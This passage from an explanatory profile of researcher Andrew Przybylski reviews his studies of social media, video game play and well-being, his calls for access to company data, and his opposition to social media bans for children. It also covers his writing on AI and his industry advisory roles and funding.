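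The researchers then followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21, who answered once a year for up to seven years. They estimated each person's usual levels of social media use and life satisfaction, then tested whether someone who used social media more than expected in one year was less satisfied than expected in the next. This accounts for stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament.

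Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. Each extra step on the survey's scale of use predicted a drop in satisfaction of 0.14 points for 12-year-old girls, 0.18 for 15-year-old boys and 0.16 for both sexes at 19. The standardised coefficients at these ages ranged from −.07 to −.13. People who were less satisfied than usual also went on to use social media slightly more, whatever their age or sex.

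With 11 ages and two sexes, the researchers estimated 22 coefficients for the effect of use on satisfaction. Seven were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. So at least some of these results probably aren't due to chance, but the ages at which sensitivity begins and ends are unclear. The estimate for girls was −0.08 at 13 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to −0.01) and −0.04 at 14 (−0.11 to 0.03). These intervals overlap, so they are weak evidence that girls' sensitivity ends at 14. Participants also estimated their own use, and another change in their lives could have affected both use and satisfaction. Still, an average close to zero across all teenagers can hide a real effect at particular ages.

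### From estimates to play records

Przybylski's work on games had the same weakness as the surveys, because it relied on players' guesses about how long they played. In 2020 he persuaded two companies to supply their records. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski studied adults who played Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville, a cartoonish shooting game, or Animal Crossing: New Horizons, in which players build a life on an island.

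Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America emailed players an invitation to a survey about their feelings over the past two weeks. The companies then sent the researchers the start and end times or durations of each respondent's sessions in that period, under a code that concealed the player's identity. The researchers linked records to answers for 471 Plants vs. Zombies players and 2,756 Animal Crossing players. On average, the Plants vs. Zombies players overestimated their play by only 1.6 hours and the Animal Crossing players by half an hour, but individual estimates were poor, with logged play explaining about 15 per cent of the variance in them.

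Players who spent more time on a game felt slightly better. For every ten extra hours of play over the two weeks, well-being was 0.10 standard deviations higher among Plants vs. Zombies players (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18) and 0.06 higher among Animal Crossing players (0.03 to 0.09). In both games, play time explained about 1 per cent of the variance in well-being. Johannes and colleagues calculated that an Animal Crossing player would need to play about 80 more hours in two weeks for well-being to rise by half a standard deviation, one proposed threshold for an improvement that people notice.

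The study surveyed players only once, so the result may only reflect happier people playing more. It also took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer other ways to spend their time. The companies invited players by email, but only 0.2 per cent of those invited for Plants vs. Zombies and 1.75 per cent of those invited for Animal Crossing took part, and they may have been unusually keen on the game.

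Seven companies took part in the study by Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*. Each provided data from one game, including Animal Crossing, the racing game Gran Turismo Sport and the space game Eve Online. The 38,935 adults in the final sample could answer three surveys about two weeks apart while the companies logged their play for six weeks. Using the same kind of model as in the study of sensitive ages, the researchers estimated whether people who played more than usual in one fortnight felt better or worse in the next, and averaged the results across the games.

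An extra hour of play a day changed mood by 0.03 points on a 13-point scale (95 per cent credible interval −0.09 to 0.16) and life satisfaction by −0.04 points on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). The researchers estimated that a typical player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice a difference in mood. Changes in well-being did not predict later play.

Motivation had a somewhat stronger association with well-being. When players' enjoyment of a game for its own sake was one point above their usual level on a 7-point scale, their life satisfaction was 0.18 points higher in the next fortnight (0.08 to 0.32). The estimate for mood was 0.10, with an interval that just reached zero. Vuorre and colleagues took this as support for Przybylski's view that quality matters more than quantity. But a typical player's motivation varied by only 0.36 points during the study, which corresponds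 to another tiny difference of about 0.06 points in life satisfaction.

The studies' designs explain at most part of the difference between the 2021 and 2022 results. The first study compared different people at one time, while the second compared the same people at different times. But the second also found that people who generally played more were not reliably happier. The link in 2021 was weak enough that the pandemic, the mix of games or the kind of player who volunteered could each account for it. The second study's intervals also allow a small effect in either direction.

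The study still relied on volunteers. At most 3 per cent of the players whom any company invited took part, and in most games well over half of the participants skipped the second survey. Those who left were younger and less satisfied with life. The estimated effect of play on mood became positive when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had felt worse than similar players who stayed, and negative when they assumed the dropouts had felt better. The study could also have missed effects that fade within hours or build up over years. Half the players were 34 or older, so the study doesn't show how games affect children.

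Both studies covered only one game per person, though participants might have been playing several others. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, tried to address this with records of 150 Nintendo Switch games. They recruited players themselves through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and preregistered the analysis. Of the 7,649 people who answered the first questionnaire, 703 American adults were in the final sample.

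Play over the previous two weeks did not predict life satisfaction, mood, depressive symptoms or general mental well-being. Before seeing the results, the researchers had decided that a difference of 0.06 points on a 5-point scale per daily hour of play would be large enough to matter. None of their estimates was precise enough to rule out a difference that large. For general well-being, for example, the estimate was 0.08, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. They therefore reported an absence of evidence for a link, rather than evidence that there is none. The results were also unclear when they measured play over other periods, from one hour to one year.

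The records were also less complete than the number of games suggests. Just over half of the sample had not played any of the games in the previous two weeks. Nintendo supplied data only on games from itself and close partners, which made up 63 per cent of the group's play on the Switch, and the participants used 2.8 gaming platforms on average. (*All BANG, little buck* later combined records from several platforms.)

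How players thought gaming affected the rest of their lives did predict their well-being. They rated on a 7-point scale whether it helped or interfered with areas such as work, friendships and daily routines, and one extra point typically went with a difference of 0.24 points in well-being. The scale was new and untested, however, and people who feel low may be quicker to blame their games.

### Facebook in 72 countries

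Vuorre and Przybylski also used company data to study social media, but only at the level of whole countries. In 2023 they compared Facebook's figures on how many people used it in 72 countries between 2008 and 2019 with survey answers from nearly a million people. Where and when more people used Facebook, well-being tended to be slightly higher. This counts against the idea that Facebook's spread brought a worldwide collapse in well-being, but country averages cannot show whether the people using Facebook felt better or worse for it. Countries may have grown richer or healthier as they came online, and a national average can rise while teenage girls become unhappier. Facebook is also a poor stand-in for Instagram or TikTok. Sieff (2024) submitted a copy of the study as evidence in the American case Zoulek v. Hass, in *Declaration of Adam Sieff and Exhibits 1-5*. Haidt and three colleagues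 have since written a critique of three studies by Vuorre and Przybylski, arguing that the studies may have obscured the impact of social media on young people.

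## Professor and public adviser: data access, social media bans and AI

Przybylski became Professor of Human Behaviour and Technology in 2022, the year he stepped down as Director of Research. He had already told politicians for several years that nobody could learn how technology affects young people without technology companies' own records. As professor he has continued to argue this, opposed social media bans for children and started to write about AI. He has also advised Google and OpenAI, which raises the question of how independent he is of the industry.

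### Access to companies' data

In May 2018 MPs on the Science and Technology Committee asked him whether social media was responsible for young people's mental health problems. He answered "In short, no" and explained that the evidence was spotty and mostly correlational. That explanation supports the weaker answer that nobody knew. He drew this distinction himself in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), warning that companies would treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. He added that games developers could already point to his own group's research to claim that there was no problem.

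He told the same committee that the information needed to settle the question was split between publicly funded surveys and games companies. Surveys such as the Millennium Cohort Study record children's families and well-being, but researchers have to ask the children what they do online, whereas games companies log what children do but don't know how they feel. He wanted a clearing house to link the two kinds of data, and teams of social scientists as large as those in physics, because a team of four or five working with Facebook or Google has to accept the company's rules. Later that year he backed MPs' call for a levy on the games industry to pay for independent research, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford academic supports call for industry levy to support independent research* (2019).

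In December 2021 he organised an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Leaks had shown that Meta had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers without publishing the results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *‘Meta must do better’* (2021) lists 19 contributors, including Orben and Vuorre. They asked Meta to open all its research on young people's mental health to independent review, share data with large studies of young people around the world, and set up an independent trust to assess its platforms' risks and benefits. Przybylski called the company's research "methodologically questionable" and objected to its secrecy.

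He set out the argument most fully in an interview for the University of Oxford's *Uncovering the impact of technology on mental health*, from around 2023. The companies' data, he said, "could prove what is harmful – and what is not." He compared restricting technology without such data to telling people to take only the blue pills when nobody knows what is in any of them. Few companies had engaged with him in the previous three years, so he wanted users to be able to donate their own data to researchers at the click of a button, and he saw "no legal or technical reason" why they couldn't.

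The law already gives people in Britain, California and Japan a right to a copy of their data. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London who appeared beside Przybylski in 2019, had used it to get Netflix's record of his choices in an interactive film. But Veale told MPs that companies sometimes refuse such requests by saying they can't verify who is asking. People who donated their data would also be volunteers, like the players in Przybylski's studies with games companies.

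Even complete records might not prove what is harmful. The games studies measured play much better than earlier surveys had, but they still couldn't establish cause and effect. Przybylski told MPs that Facebook's iPhone app had come in 34 versions with slightly different notifications. If a company assigns such versions at random, comparing their users would show more about cause and effect than a log of hours.

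### The Online Safety Bill

The UK's Online Safety Bill required platforms to do more to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content. In the Oxford interview, Przybylski said the bill had "no scientific foundation" and that there was no reason to think it would help. He feared haphazard limits would take away people's civil rights, particularly young people's.

After Parliament passed the bill in 2023, he predicted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news Online Safety Bill will become law* that companies would find it easy to challenge changes based on unreliable evidence. He wanted researchers independent of both the companies and the regulator to check whether each change had measurable benefits.

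His criticism applies more strongly to the parts of the law that depend on claims about mental health than to the parts that deal with illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Parliament doesn't need a study of users' well-being to justify removing that material.

He also disputes the timing of the rise in self-harm that campaigners often cite against social media, telling his interviewer that it started around 2000, before smartphones and Instagram. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee, who criticised Orben and Przybylski by name, said that hospital admissions for self-harm in Britain and the United States were stable until 2012 and had more than doubled by 2015. Neither date would show what caused the rise. Przybylski did not say which measure he meant, and admissions can diverge from self-harm in the population because many people who hurt themselves never go to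 hospital.

### Banning children from social media

Przybylski has not always opposed acting on incomplete evidence. In 2018 he told MPs that precaution was "generally a good idea, with some caveats." He said governments should learn from other countries' failures, and should either evaluate any new rule or give it a sunset clause, under which it would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. As an example of failure he cited South Korea, which barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021. He said the South Korean government took six years to check whether the law worked, then found no fall in technology addiction and an average gain of two minutes' sleep a night. By 2019 he was comparing precaution that "just shuts it all down" to abstinence-only sex education.

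He also doubted that age checks would work. Korean children had borrowed their parents' identity cards to play World of Warcraft. He joked that age checks on pornography would be an excellent IT course for British teenagers, but he worried that they would turn to insecure services and that filters would block information about sexual health.

Przybylski's author page at BBC Science Focus, *Prof Andrew Przybylski*, lists his article "A social media ban for children would actually solve nothing." Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), with Przybylski as last author, gave more detailed reasons in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* written after Australia legislated in November 2024 to ban under-16s from having accounts. They argued that age limits draw attention away from regulating harmful content, and either leave enforcement to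 parents or push platforms into using unproven technology to estimate people's ages. They also cited China's limit of three hours of games a week for under-18s, which one study suggested had not reduced heavy play. Przybylski has also argued from children's rights. In a December 2025 television interview, summarised by the Oxford Internet Institute, he said children should have the right to information, to play and to interact with the people around them.

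On 15 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the UK would follow Australia. Nash (2026), in *Expert Comment*, reports that the ban will probably cover Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X but not messaging services such as WhatsApp. Under-16s are also expected to lose live-streaming and contact with strangers on other services, and under-18s will not be allowed to have romantic or intimate conversations with AI chatbots. Nine in ten of the parents who answered the government's consultation were in favour. The ban is due to start in spring 2027, according to Dixon, in *Why is banning social media for under 16s wrong?*

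The best argument for acting now is that waiting also carries risks. When an MP asked in 2018 about research on younger children, Przybylski said that a proposed new cohort study could provide an answer in seven years, by which time an eight-year-old would be 15. Because the companies hold much of the evidence, a government that insists on proof before acting also gives them a reason to withhold it.

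Another witness before the UK Parliament pointed out that nobody needs a randomised trial to know that parachutes save lives, and that society protects children offline without demanding this level of evidence. The parachute comparison is weak because a parachute's effect is enormous and obvious, while the associations between social media and well-being are mostly small. The comparison with offline safeguards is better, since parents and governments routinely keep children away from things they reasonably suspect are harmful, particularly when the child loses little by it.

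A ban could also produce evidence that surveys can't. Researchers could compare countries before and after a ban to test Haidt's claim that social media harms even teenagers who don't use it. They would need to start collecting data early enough, and the ban would have to keep children off the platforms.

Nash reports that platforms have so far removed 4.7 million accounts under Australia's ban, but that around 70 per cent of under-age children kept theirs, according to a survey of parents. The regulator saw no clear fall in children's reports of harm. Parents most often said that their child kept an account because nobody had yet asked the child to prove their age. These results are therefore poor evidence of what an enforced ban would do, but they do support Przybylski's doubts about enforcement.

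Nash, a colleague of his at the Oxford Internet Institute, also notes that Australian children whose accounts were closed found it harder to get news, and that disabled and LGBTQ+ teenagers often rely on social media for support. How much these possible losses matter depends partly on how likely a ban is to help, and Przybylski's collaborators are less dismissive of bans than he is in his headline. Ballou, in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments about social media restrictions*, said that a ban "may well have benefits for early adolescents" but that the evidence was not yet available. Orben, in the University of Cambridge's *Social media ban for under 16s in the UK*, urged the government to stay flexible because the ban would not be a "one-stop solution." Her 2022 study with Przybylski linked heavier use to lower life satisfaction a year later at some of the ages that the ban would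 cover. "Solve nothing" is therefore too strong, and his earlier position, that a precautionary rule needs an evaluation and an end date, is easier to defend.

### From social media to AI

In the Oxford interview, Przybylski predicted that a panic about generative AI would soon follow those about TikTok, Instagram and Pokémon Go. Public concern did grow, and the UK's new rules on romantic chatbots are one result. But "panic" implies that the concern is exaggerated, and there was little evidence either way when he made the prediction. His published work on AI is about users' mental health.

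In the Lancet paper, Mansfield and colleagues cite figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showing that two in five British children aged 7 to 12 and four in five teenagers aged 13 to 17 used generative AI. To help researchers avoid repeating the mistakes of social media research, they examined the 25 published reviews of it that had attracted the most attention online. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four took quality into account in their main findings. In two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, better studies found smaller or more consistent effects. Choosing reviews by online attention is a sensible way to find influential ones, though it may miss the best ones.

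The table sets the five failings they identify beside their main recommendations for AI.

| Stage of research | Failing in work on social media | Recommendation for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Blames trends in mental health on one technology | Ask how children can adapt well, without presuming harm |
| Measures | Relies on users' estimates of screen time | Interview children and developers, then record which AI tools children use and how |
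| Samples | Leaves out most poorer countries and many minorities | Build AI use into new long-term studies, planned with researchers in poorer countries |
| Design | Mostly correlational, and often ignores that low mood may increase use | State the causal question precisely, and run randomised experiments where possible |
| Policy | Treats correlations as proof of harm | Keep reviews continuously updated, and grade the strength of the evidence |

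The recommendation on causal questions is the most useful. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect before they analyse any data. In the dispute with Twenge and Haidt over control variables, for example, each side would have had to say whether teenagers' closeness to their parents affects their social media use or the reverse. Drawing the diagram makes researchers state their assumptions, though it can't show whether those assumptions are right.

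They also propose a shared list of measures and a ranking of possible harms from AI, with sexual exploitation and trafficking among the gravest. To get data, they again recommend asking users to donate it, along with running experiments on mock platforms. In *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for studying the impact of artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), Przybylski said the aim was a framework to "hold big tech firms accountable." He warned that without one, people could feel as helpless about AI in ten years as they now do about social media.

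Mansfield and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of comparing AI with social media. AI will be part of so many apps and school systems that hours of use will be an even less meaningful measure than they are for social media. Chatbots can also act as therapists or companions, so the possible benefits and harms are more varied.

They do not discuss some other differences. On social media, most of what a teenager sees comes from other people, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Researchers can test it by posing as a distressed 14-year-old, without waiting for the company to share data. A single conversation that encourages self-harm would be a serious failure even if the average user's well-being never changed, and the large surveys that Przybylski knows best would be unlikely to detect it. Experiments may also be easier, because someone who gives up a chatbot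 for a month doesn't lose touch with friends who still use it. But companies replace their models so often that a long-term study may describe a product that no longer exists.

Other researchers also favour regulating products over setting age limits, as the Lancet paper does. Responding to the June announcement in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2026), researchers from its Department of Psychiatry argued that children's safety depends more on how companies design platforms and AI systems than on who can use them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*, Oxford researcher Madeline Reinecke called the age limit for romantic chatbots reasonable but said that it covers only a small part of what worries young people most.

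### Advisory roles, funding and independence

Przybylski's Oxford profile, as the Oxford Internet Institute had it in May 2026, gives most of his recent advisory roles.

| Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sync Digital Wellbeing Program | Scientific adviser | 2022–2024 |
| Google Expert Advisory on Youth and Tech | Adviser | 2025 |
| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Adviser | 2025 |
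| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Adviser on a Cambridge-led study of smartphones and social media | 2025 |
| UK Department for Culture, Media and Sport | Member of its College of Experts | Current in May 2026 |

Sync is a programme of Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia that the oil company Saudi Aramco set up. Przybylski and Vuorre have also contributed to a joint project of Meta and the non-profit Center for Open Science that is meant to give independent researchers access to Meta's data. They declared in the Lancet paper that the Center had invited them, that their contributions did not need Meta's approval, and that nobody had promised them anything in return.

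OpenAI announced its council in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app, Sora, affect users' well-being. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed Przybylski among the eight members. In January 2026 his Oxford profile still described him as a member of both the OpenAI council and the Google group, but by May it mentioned only advice given in 2025. By June, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six members, without Przybylski or Sara Johansen of Stanford. There appears to be no public explanation for the change.

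Most of his known research funding comes from charities and the government. The Huo Family Foundation has given his programme about £1.3 million since 2019, and the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funding body, supports his current work. Earlier funders include the British Academy, the Leverhulme Trust and the children's charity Barnardo's. According to his profile, he gives any fees from industry to charity and follows Oxford's code on academic integrity.

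Giving fees away deals with personal profit, but industry ties can affect research in other ways. A scientist who needs a company's data has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the company can choose whom to help. Przybylski described this problem in 2019, when he told MPs that Facebook and Google "set the rules" for small academic teams. Preregistration and open data let other researchers check how he analysed the data a company gave him, but not what data the company withheld.

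His disclosures have not been entirely consistent. In the Lancet paper he declared that he received funding as a consultant to Sync. But when he commented on the Online Safety Bill in 2023, during his time with Sync, the Science Media Centre recorded that he had no conflicts of interest. Sync is not a social media company, so he may not have thought it relevant, but naming it would have let readers judge whether it was.

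None of this shows that industry ties have influenced his findings, and he has publicly criticised Meta and called for levies on games companies. In the longer term, he aims to depend less on companies' goodwill. His group is working on an open-source method for collecting players' game records without direct collaboration with the industry.
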